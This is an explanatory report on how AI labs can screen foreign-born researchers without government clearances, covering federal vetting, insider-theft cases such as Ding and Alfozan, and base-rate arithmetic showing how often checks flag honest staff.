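# Screening foreign-born AI researchers without government background investigations

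## What a government background investigation does, and whom AI labs employ

Personnel screening means deciding whom to trust before giving them access to something valuable, and checking afterwards that they can still be trusted. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the valuable things are unpublished research and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access to the research or weights steals, leaks or sabotages them, by choice, under pressure or through deception.

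Governments reduce that risk among their own staff with background investigations, which examine a person's history using records and interviews that private employers cannot obtain. AI labs recruit much of their research staff from abroad and cannot order these investigations. They rely instead on the visa screening the state has already done, checks on degrees and past jobs, questions about foreign ties, and limits on what each employee can access.

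Suppose a lab wants to hire a researcher who earned her first degree in China, worked for five years at a company in Beijing and has published excellent papers. The lab can read her papers and test her skill, but it will struggle to learn whether she ever had trouble with the police there, what she promised in return for a state scholarship, or whether an official has recently visited her parents. Former colleagues may not want to talk to an American company. Those years are an unverifiable history, a period for which no independent source will confirm or deny what the person says. This is not evidence against her, because an honest researcher and a recruited agent could submit the same CV.

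### The federal process

The US government's vetting procedure is the natural standard for comparison. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide for applicants published by the research organization RAND, divides the procedure into six steps, though many posts need fewer. The first step is sponsorship. A federal agency offers someone a position, directly or through a contractor, on condition that they pass vetting. If the work involves classified information, the agency or an approved contractor also sponsors the person for a security clearance, which is a government decision, made after an investigation, that the person may receive such information. Applicants cannot start the process themselves.

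The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about arrests, drug use, money and foreign contacts. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the section on contacts is meant to capture not only family but any non-citizen with whom the applicant has a close or continuing relationship, including ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation through a spouse or partner. After receiving the form, the agency runs a first screening, which checks identity, citizenship and credit and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. Some agencies let the person start work at this point on an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time.

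An investigator then verifies the answers, collects records, searches more databases and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant, her references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of these investigations. The decision belongs to an adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency, who weighs the file against published criteria. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a medical examination. One agency may accept a risk that another refuses.

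After a favourable decision, a person enters continuous vetting. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every five to ten years. Now an automated system keeps checking them against databases in seven areas: links to terrorism, crimes, suspicious movements of money, trips abroad, credit files, public records and anything else the particular agency needs to know. Vetted staff also have to report changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others.

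An investigation may take a month or two for a low-risk post and several months or longer for a clearance, according to Walsh and colleagues. DCSA's *FAQs* list foreign contacts and extensive travel among the factors that complicate and lengthen a case. The researcher from Beijing, if she qualified at all, would therefore face one of the longer investigations.

### What an employer can copy

A private employer can do much of this itself. It can write a questionnaire, call references, buy a credit report or criminal-record search from a commercial agency, judge the results against written criteria, and repeat the process every year. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, recommends a similar process for the few employees who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards. It would include a detailed questionnaire, continuous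 vetting, and criteria that the lab adapts from the government's. For most staff, the article proposes only a check of immigration status and a search of government watch lists.

A lab cannot access federal law-enforcement and financial records, the terrorism and travel data used in continuous vetting, or the intelligence services' files. If an American intelligence service has come across a researcher's name in connection with a foreign intelligence officer, a federal adjudicator may hear of it, but the lab will not. Federal interviewers can also ask about citizenship, contact with foreign nationals, debts and marital status, which a RAND report describes as legally off limits in ordinary hiring interviews.

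A federal investigation would not fill in the Beijing years, however. None of the six steps gives investigators access to Chinese police records, and an American investigator is hardly better placed than a lab to interview a former manager in Beijing. For those years, the government's advantages are its intelligence holdings and, as the adjudication criteria show, its freedom to refuse anyone it is still unsure about.

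### Why a lab cannot request a clearance

Two rules limit which lab employees can get security clearances, one covering companies and one covering individuals. The first is that a company needs its own approval before any of its staff can see classified information. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for that approval itself. A government contracting agency or an already approved contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a genuine government requirement. A lab's wish to protect its weights is reasonable, but the weights are commercial property, so protecting them does not create such a need. A lab with a classified contract can get clearances for the employees who work on that contract, but not for the rest of its staff.

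The other rule is that only US citizens can be eligible for classified information. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces it to Executive Order 12968. A narrow exception, the Limited Access Authorization, covers non-citizens with a rare or urgently needed skill, but the government must generally show that no cleared person is available. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorization allows access no higher than Secret, the middle of the three classification levels, and only for one named project, ending when the project ends. The person still goes through a full investigation, which in some cases requires extra forms for countries where she has lived in the past ten years. The exception is useless for vetting a research department, because it too requires a need for classified information.

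AI labs may get more government help with vetting. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests this could appeal to both sides, because the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. A lab could ask for this help, but a memorandum of this kind does not entitle the lab to receive it.

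### The adjudicative guidelines

Adjudicators use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4. Its thirteen guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, debt, alcohol and the misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it, and the adjudicator must weigh the whole person, including favourable information. SEAD-4 is often recommended to labs that want their own written criteria, so its treatment of foreign ties is worth reading closely.

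Guideline A, on allegiance, covers support for sabotage, espionage, terrorism and similar acts. It is of little help in assessing a stranger because, in its own words, "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators."

Guideline B, on foreign influence, matters most here. It treats foreign contacts and interests as a concern when they divide a person's allegiance or leave her open to manipulation, pressure or coercion. Relatives, property or business interests abroad can raise the concern, as can failure to report a foreign association. The adjudicator should also consider the country, particularly whether it is known to target US citizens for sensitive information. Factors that can ease the concern include casual and infrequent contact, relatives whose positions make a conflict unlikely, and "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States".

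Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers acts that favour another country over the United States, such as taking a post in a foreign government or army, or hiding a foreign passport from a security officer. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone, and using the rights that come with it does not either, unless there is an objective conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment.

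On paper, naturalized and dual citizens face the same rules as everyone else. Walsh and colleagues add that there is no blacklist of countries and that the common standards no longer require anyone to give up a foreign passport, as some departments did before 2017, although individual agencies may set stricter terms. In practice, the burden is uneven. ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances* warns that naturalized applicants will probably face more questions about foreign influence and preference. This follows from Guideline B, under which a citizen with parents in Beijing has more to explain than one with parents in Oslo. Applicants can meet the burden. In one Department of Defense (2017) case, the government objected under Guideline B to a person's ties to Afghanistan, but the person was found eligible for access to sensitive information after a hearing. *Pick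 a Side*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, calls instead for a ban on dual citizens' access to classified information.

SEAD-4's rule that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security" is the hardest part for a lab to adopt. A government that cannot find out about an applicant's five years in Beijing may refuse a clearance, since it has many other citizens to choose from and no one is entitled to a clearance. A lab that adopted the same rule would reject people because of what it had failed to learn about them, in a field where, on the figures below, most of the leading researchers studied abroad.

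### Four kinds of status

Discussions of "foreign" staff often conflate groups that the law treats differently. Foreign-born researchers were born abroad, and many are citizens of the country they work in. On the clearance forms, a foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. A permanent resident, or green-card holder, may live and work in the United States indefinitely but remains a foreign national. A naturalized citizen has acquired US citizenship and is no longer a foreign national, even if she keeps her old passport.

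Visa screening, export rules and security clearances depend on immigration status in different ways. A researcher who comes to California on a temporary work visa after five years in Beijing has been through visa screening and cannot hold a clearance. She also counts as a foreign person under export law, so showing her controlled technology is legally an export to her home country (a "deemed export"). Once she has a green card, the export rule no longer applies to her, but she still cannot hold a clearance. Once she naturalizes, visa rules no longer apply to her either, and she can hold a clearance if somebody sponsors her. These changes in status do not make her years in Beijing any easier to check.

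Citizenship or immigration status determines which legal checks apply to a person, but it is a poor guide to how much of the person's past an employer can confirm. An American by birth who spent a decade at a company in Shenzhen has an unverifiable history that none of these categories capture, while a colleague who left China at age three has almost no unverifiable history.

### Who works in American AI

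Nobody publishes a count of AI researchers by immigration status. The best figures cover authors at NeurIPS, the field's largest and most prestigious conference, which accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, used the country where authors at the 2022 conference earned their first degree as a proxy for origin. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) re-examined the tracker's original sample of 675 authors from 2019. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (March 2026) applied the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference.

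Two other figures often appear beside these but measure different things. Just Security cites one, an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The other, from the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), covers new graduates.

| Source | Population | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | NeurIPS 2019 authors at US institutions | Country of first degree | US 31%, China 27%, Europe 11%, India 11% |
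| MacroPolo | NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions | Country of first degree | US and China together 75% |
| The Economist | NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions | Country of first degree | China about 35%, US about the same |
| CSET, cited by Just Security | Leading US-based AI researchers, July 2023 | Born or educated abroad | About 70% |
| White House | AI-relevant PhD graduates in the US | Citizenship | Nearly half non-citizens |

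For 2022, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese part of the 75% at 38 percentage points, which leaves about 37 for the United States. The three conference samples therefore agree fairly well that about two-thirds of the leading researchers at American institutions took their first degree in another country. Across the samples, the Chinese share has grown from about a quarter to about a third.

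The country of a person's first degree is a rough proxy for where they come from. Someone who moved from China to the US at ten and later went to Berkeley counts as American in these tables, and an American who studied in Toronto counts as Canadian. The first kind of case is probably much more common, so the samples are more likely to understate the foreign-born share than to overstate it. We also can't tell from the samples how many of these people are now citizens, and therefore how many could ever hold a clearance or how many the export rules cover. The White House figure is based on citizenship at graduation, and some of those graduates will since have become permanent residents or citizens.

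The samples also represent American AI research in general better than they represent the labs that hold the most valuable model weights. The Economist points out that leading American talent increasingly works in secretive companies, and that Chinese researchers may have stronger career reasons to present at conferences.

The labs publish no company-level numbers, and the outside evidence is thin. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but those credited include marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China, which could refer to birth, schooling or nationality. Because the two figures count different things about different kinds of staff, the gap between them doesn't show how the companies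 differ.

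## How insiders with foreign links have acted, and what a check at hiring could have shown

A check at hiring can find only what happened before the person started work. Whether it would have stopped a particular insider therefore depends on when that person began to serve a foreign interest, and that timing varies a good deal across the known cases.

Some insiders agree to help a foreign government before they apply for the job. Others take the job honestly, and a government later recruits them with money or an appeal to loyalty, or may threaten their relatives. Some applicants use a false identity, so the employer does not know whom it has hired. Other insiders work for no government and steal to start a company abroad or to sell to a foreign buyer.

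### Stealing for oneself

The best-documented theft from an AI company seems to have been a private venture. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. His work on the software that runs AI chips in Google's supercomputing data centres gave him legitimate access to the designs he later took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying them on 21 May 2022, three years into the job. He pasted material from Google files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid notice. Within a year he had taken more than 1,000 files.

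In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, paying about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors for Rongshu, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for three more weeks, until Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched its logs and found the older uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China.

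In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the prosecutors' evidence included his application to a talent programme in Shanghai, a state scheme that rewards researchers for bringing their work to China.

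On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to officials, only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

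The acquittal matters less to a lab than to prosecutors, because designs copied for a Shanghai start-up are out of the company's control whoever benefits. Nothing in the indictment suggests wrongdoing before May 2022, so even a perfect investigation in early 2019 would probably have found nothing unusual. The first warning signs arose at Google, when the engineer copied the designs and then spent five months in China. Google already logged file transfers and told staff to report remote work from abroad.

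Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, took more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including designs for technology to detect missile launches. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. The company had hired him in January 2023, and he began copying files within three months. Prosecutors found that he had been applying to Chinese talent programmes since about 2014, while working for other American technology firms. A complete search of his past would have uncovered those applications, but in practice an employer would have had to rely on Gong to disclose them, because the records were in his private files and in Chinese offices. The visa and export rules also did not cover him, because he was a US citizen.

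An insider may sell to buyers outside his home country. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for Western governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, having sold at least eight tools to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for cryptocurrency. The United States sanctioned the broker and its owner four months later, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency, so he had already passed a government's vetting, and a rule that sorted applicants by country would also have cleared him.

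### Recruitment on the job

Ahmad Abouammo managed Middle East media partnerships at Twitter's San Francisco office from 2013 to 2015. While there, he gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents who used the platform, and the official wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary for federal defence lawyers. Prosecutors say the same official recruited a second employee, the Saudi engineer Ali Alzabarah, who looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Twitter confronted Alzabarah that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial.

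A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, along with fraud and other charges. He received more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one count, for falsifying an invoice to obstruct the FBI, but his conviction as a Saudi agent still stands. Abouammo made the invoice at home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have charged him with that count there and not in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026).

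Both men joined Twitter in 2013, and the official began cultivating Abouammo in 2014 with gifts that included a luxury watch. A check in 2013 could have shown that they spoke Arabic and had ties to the region, which was part of the reason to hire Abouammo. The useful warning signs appeared later, when they accepted gifts from an official and accessed user accounts they had no work reason to access.

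Prosecutors suspect something similar at OpenAI but have not proved it. OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, as an engineer in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta and at a start-up, so OpenAI could check his recent career with American employers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code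 or customer data.

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The suggestion of foreign involvement comes mainly from prosecutors' arguments for keeping him in jail, described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan signalled agreement. He allegedly said he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. When the FBI arrested him, he was days away from a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, booked for the start of his parental leave.

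These messages are also consistent with an ordinary job offer. Alfozan's lawyer wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. On 24 November, magistrate judge Alex Tse, who had ordered Alfozan held in October as a flight risk, allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing was scheduled for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

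If the allegations are true, a perfect check in July 2025 might have found the friendship with the royal, because prosecutors say the messages began around the start of that year. OpenAI would then have had to decide what the friendship meant. Knowing a prince is legal, and it may not be unusual for a Saudi engineer with a successful career abroad. According to prosecutors, the first sign of anything worse came more than a year after he joined, when he was near a room he had no reason to visit.

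### Already recruited, or not who they say they are

People who call for better vetting usually have in mind an insider like Ji Chaoqun. He came from China to study engineering in Chicago in 2013 and was soon working for an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He gathered biographical details on engineers and scientists as possible recruits. In 2016 he joined the US Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with useful skills. On his application he denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years. A jury convicted him in 2022.

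Before he enlisted, he had met privately in China with an intelligence officer, and a perfect check would have found this. But the meetings would not appear in records from a university, former employer or the police. At best they would be in an intelligence service's files, which a lab cannot see.

North Korean workers are a more common problem for technology companies, and one that is easier to address. North Korea's government sends programmers, many of them based in China or Russia, to find remote jobs under other people's names and takes most of what they earn. An applicant typically borrows or steals a real American's identity, interviews by video and asks the employer to send a laptop to a US address. An accomplice there keeps the laptop running alongside dozens of others, and the worker logs in to it from abroad, so the connection appears to come from an American home.

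Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her house in Arizona. Prosecutors said her scheme placed workers at 309 US businesses and brought in $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Most of these workers seem to be after wages, but some also take data. Prosecutors described one who accessed export-controlled files in early 2024 at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

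The security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that in July 2024 it hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews, a reference check and a background check. The background check found nothing because the engineer was using the identity of a real American with a clean record. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company's security software detected the malware that evening.

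A perfect check would have stopped all of these hires, and a fairly cheap one might have too. The check needs to establish that the applicant is the person described in the documents, so an employer can ask applicants to appear in person with identification and can refuse to send equipment to an address that does not match. Researching the CV further would not help, because the history on it is true of somebody else. These applicants also pose as Americans, so a company that scrutinized foreign-born candidates most closely would probably miss them.

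Anthropic warned about false identities in its 2026 stock-market filing. Companies list many risks in such filings, including some they have never experienced, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic has encountered false identities.

### Pressure through relatives

The Chinese state might put pressure on a researcher through parents in Beijing, and there is good evidence that it does this to some people. In 2017 a group working for China flew a former official's elderly father to New Jersey to persuade the son to go home and face charges. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the harassment in 2023. In 2020 Amnesty International published accounts from Uyghurs abroad who said Chinese police had threatened their families to make them inform on others in the diaspora. The Uyghur cases are closer to what a lab fears, since the aim was to turn someone into a source.

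There is much less evidence that such threats lead to thefts of technology. The public record doesn't show that anyone threatened the insider's family in any of the thefts described so far. Ding wanted a company, Williams and Abouammo took money, and prosecutors portray Alfozan as a willing recruit. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the US Defense Department also found that coercion was rarely a motive among Americans who spied between 1947 and 2015.

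Coercion of researchers is plausible but poorly documented. Coerced insiders may be harder to detect because they have every reason to keep quiet while their relatives remain within reach, and those who refuse may resign. But a defendant facing years in prison also has a strong incentive to tell the judge about any threats, and few seem to have done so. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that someone is already using every researcher's family in China as leverage. A check at hiring could at most reveal that the relatives exist. It could not show whether an official would call on them three years later, and the employee would probably be the first to know if one did.

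### Insiders with no foreign link

Jack Teixeira was born in the United States and served in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had been through the full federal background investigation and held a Top Secret clearance when, in 2022 and 2023, he posted classified documents to friends on Discord, a chat platform, apparently to impress them. He received fifteen years in prison. A check could have found that his school suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, but that hardly suggested he would leak documents. The better warning came in September 2022, seven months before the FBI arrested him, when a superior caught him taking notes on classified material.

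These cases are a selected sample, because in each one somebody noticed, the employer went to the authorities and prosecutors brought charges. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, and a skilled spy may never be noticed. Ding's theft went undetected for a year and a half even though it was disorganized, so a more organized one could go undetected for longer. If states have placed patient, well-trained agents in AI labs, those agents are the least likely to appear here, and the cases would understate how useful history checks are.

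Publicity distorts the picture in the other direction, because foreigners are overrepresented in famous cases. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, remarked on how quickly the FBI moved and how publicly it announced the arrest. An American who takes files to a local rival is more likely to face a civil suit that few people read about. Famous cases also leave out the many researchers who have family in China, take long trips there or receive job offers from Chinese companies, and have never stolen anything.

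## How often a check is wrong when spies are rare

A staff check's sensitivity is the share of malicious insiders it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest employees it passes. The chance that a flagged person is a malicious insider depends on both, and on the base rate, which is the share of staff who are malicious insiders. If malicious insiders are very rare, even a good check will flag mostly honest people, because there are so many more of them.

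Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*, which is one minus the specificity. Out of *N* employees, the check correctly flags *s* × *b* × *N* insiders and wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* honest people. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule:

chance that a flagged person is an insider = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

### A lab with two insiders

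Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, of whom 500 come from country X, and there is one malicious insider among the 500 and another among the remaining 1,500. The check catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. All of these numbers are assumed. On average, the results would be:

| Group | Insiders flagged | Honest staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
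| Country X (500) | 0.8 | 25 | 3.1% |
| Everyone else (1,500) | 0.8 | 75 | 1.1% |
| Whole lab (2,000) | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |

In this example, a flag raises the odds that someone is an insider sixteenfold. But those odds start at about one in a thousand, so the check still flags about 62 honest people for every insider it catches. For a flagged person to be as likely to be an insider as not, the check could wrongly flag only about two of the 1,998 honest staff.

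A second check on the people flagged by the first would help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about one in five of those who failed both would be an insider, although the two checks together would miss 36% of insiders. But the mistakes may well not be independent, because a gap in someone's records from Beijing could easily cause them to fail both checks.

The example assumes that the check catches 80% of insiders, but most known insiders turned after they were hired, so no check at hiring is likely to catch that many. It also assumes that the check is equally accurate for both groups, but honest people from country X may have records that are harder to confirm. If the check wrongly flagged 15% of them instead of 5%, a flagged person from country X would be no more likely to be an insider than a flagged person from anywhere else.

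The lab could instead bar everyone from country X, which would remove one insider and 499 honest people but leave the other insider in place. As a test, nationality would have a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 25%, far worse than the imaginary check.

### What the polygraph showed

The best-known calculation of this kind is for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) explains that Congress banned employers from using lie detectors but exempted government agencies, so the polygraph is not really an option for a lab. But the same calculation applies to any check of similar accuracy.

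The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the research arm of the US National Academies, used a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90% of the time. The reviewers thought the polygraph would be less accurate in real screening. Because an examiner can choose how strong a response counts as a failure, the reviewers calculated results for a suspicious setting and a friendly one.

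| Setting | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

The suspicious setting catches most of the spies but also flags 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. The friendly setting clears nearly all the loyal employees but misses eight spies out of ten. The trade-off is this poor mainly because so few of the employees are spies. If examiners gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty.

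False alarms did real damage. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. The National Research Council found that many security officials believed a pass cleared someone of suspicion, although a pass adds very little information when spies are so rare. It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three tests over 15 years of spying.

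The reviewers advised agencies that kept polygraph screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen staff without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A lab that discovers a factual discrepancy, such as a degree that a university cannot find, is in a better position than a polygraph examiner because it can ask the applicant about it and check again.

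### Espionage by place of birth

Base rates are unknown because nobody can count spies who were never caught. The fullest public attempt to compare rates by origin comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) lists 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spying on US soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 have no known birthplace.

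The list is deliberately broad. It includes fugitives and people awaiting trial as well as people convicted, and 815 of the 1,485 had broken the Arms Export Control Act. Many of those 815 were smuggling guns to Mexican criminals, which has little to do with the threat to an AI lab. The table therefore also shows Nowrasteh's figures without the arms cases.

| Birthplace | All identified spies | Annual chance | Without arms cases | Annual chance |
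|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| India | 26 | 1 in 2.7 million | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |

Leaving out the arms cases, someone born in China was about 42 times as likely as someone born in the United States to become an identified spy in a given year, but both rates were tiny. At the Chinese-born rate, a lab with 500 Chinese-born employees would expect one identified spy about every 1,200 years. The true rate at an AI lab is surely higher, because its secrets are more valuable than those in most workplaces and some spies escape notice, but nobody knows how much higher.

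The ratio of 42 is also a poor guide to how two colleagues at a lab compare. It compares Chinese-born people, many of whom came to study or work in technical fields, with all native-born people, including children, pensioners and others who have no access to trade secrets. Comparing engineers with engineers would probably narrow the gap. Nowrasteh's population count biases the ratio in the other direction. He adds every temporary visitor's arrival to the number of residents, so a week's holiday counts as much as a year's residence, which lowers the foreign rates.

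The data also depend on whom prosecutors pursued. The authorities identified 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. More spying and more searching may both have contributed to the rise, and the data can't separate their effects. Nowrasteh suspects that the government has often dealt quietly with spies from friendly countries or ignored them, which would make less friendly countries look worse by comparison.

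Mistaken accusations may inflate the figures too. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, Kim estimated that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Kim acknowledges that people who weren't convicted of espionage may still be guilty, and that real differences in offending may explain part of the disparity in charges. If his two figures held for everyone in the Cato data, correcting for them would only reduce the ratio from 42 to about 38. The gap would disappear only if investigators were dozens of times better at catching Chinese-born spies than native-born ones, or if the difference in occupations were enormous. Origin probably does affect the odds that someone is a spy, but nobody has measured by how much for people doing the same job.

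Origin is much less useful for predicting who will spy for China. Of the 276 people on Nowrasteh's list who did so, 171 were born in China and 65 in the United States. These figures may overstate the Chinese-born share, because Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their home country unless there was evidence otherwise.

The Defense Department study by Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers a longer period but includes only US citizens, 209 in all. Of the 67 whose offenses began after 1989, 44 (about two-thirds) were born in the United States and 23 were naturalized. Naturalized citizens make up well under a tenth of all US citizens, so they are also overrepresented here. Nineteen of the 44 native-born offenders had business or professional connections abroad, which a rule based on birthplace would have ignored. Herbig also found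 that 37 of the 67 held a security clearance of Secret or higher when they began, so more than half had already passed a government investigation.

Newer figures are less informative. In February 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) listed more than 60 cases of Chinese espionage on US soil in four years, according to Highland County Press' *'China Threat Snapshot' reveals 60-plus cases of espionage since 2021*. The list mixes trade secret theft with harassment of dissidents and obstruction of justice. Because it covers only China, it can't be used to compare Chinese-born people with anyone else.

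### How far origin should steer the checking

William Press, a computational scientist, showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that concentrating checks on the groups with the highest rates is less efficient than it may seem, even if origin shifts the odds. He considered a search for one wrongdoer at a checkpoint that picks people at random and keeps no record of whom it has checked. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that person *i* is the wrongdoer and *qᵢ* the share of checks that fall on that person. The average number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* over the whole population.

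If everyone has an equal chance of being picked, it takes an average of *N* checks to find the wrongdoer, where *N* is the size of the population. Picking people in proportion to their probability of guilt also takes an average of *N* checks, because the checkpoint keeps rechecking the same innocent people with high probabilities. The best strategy is to check people in proportion to the square root of their probability. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as average to be the wrongdoer should get three times as many checks, but the method needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get.

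In the imaginary lab, a person from country X is three times as likely as anyone else to be an insider. If the lab has one insider, who is equally likely to be from X or from elsewhere, finding that person would take an average of 2,000 random checks. Press's best strategy would check people from X about 1.7 times as often as others and would take about 1,870 checks, roughly 7% fewer.

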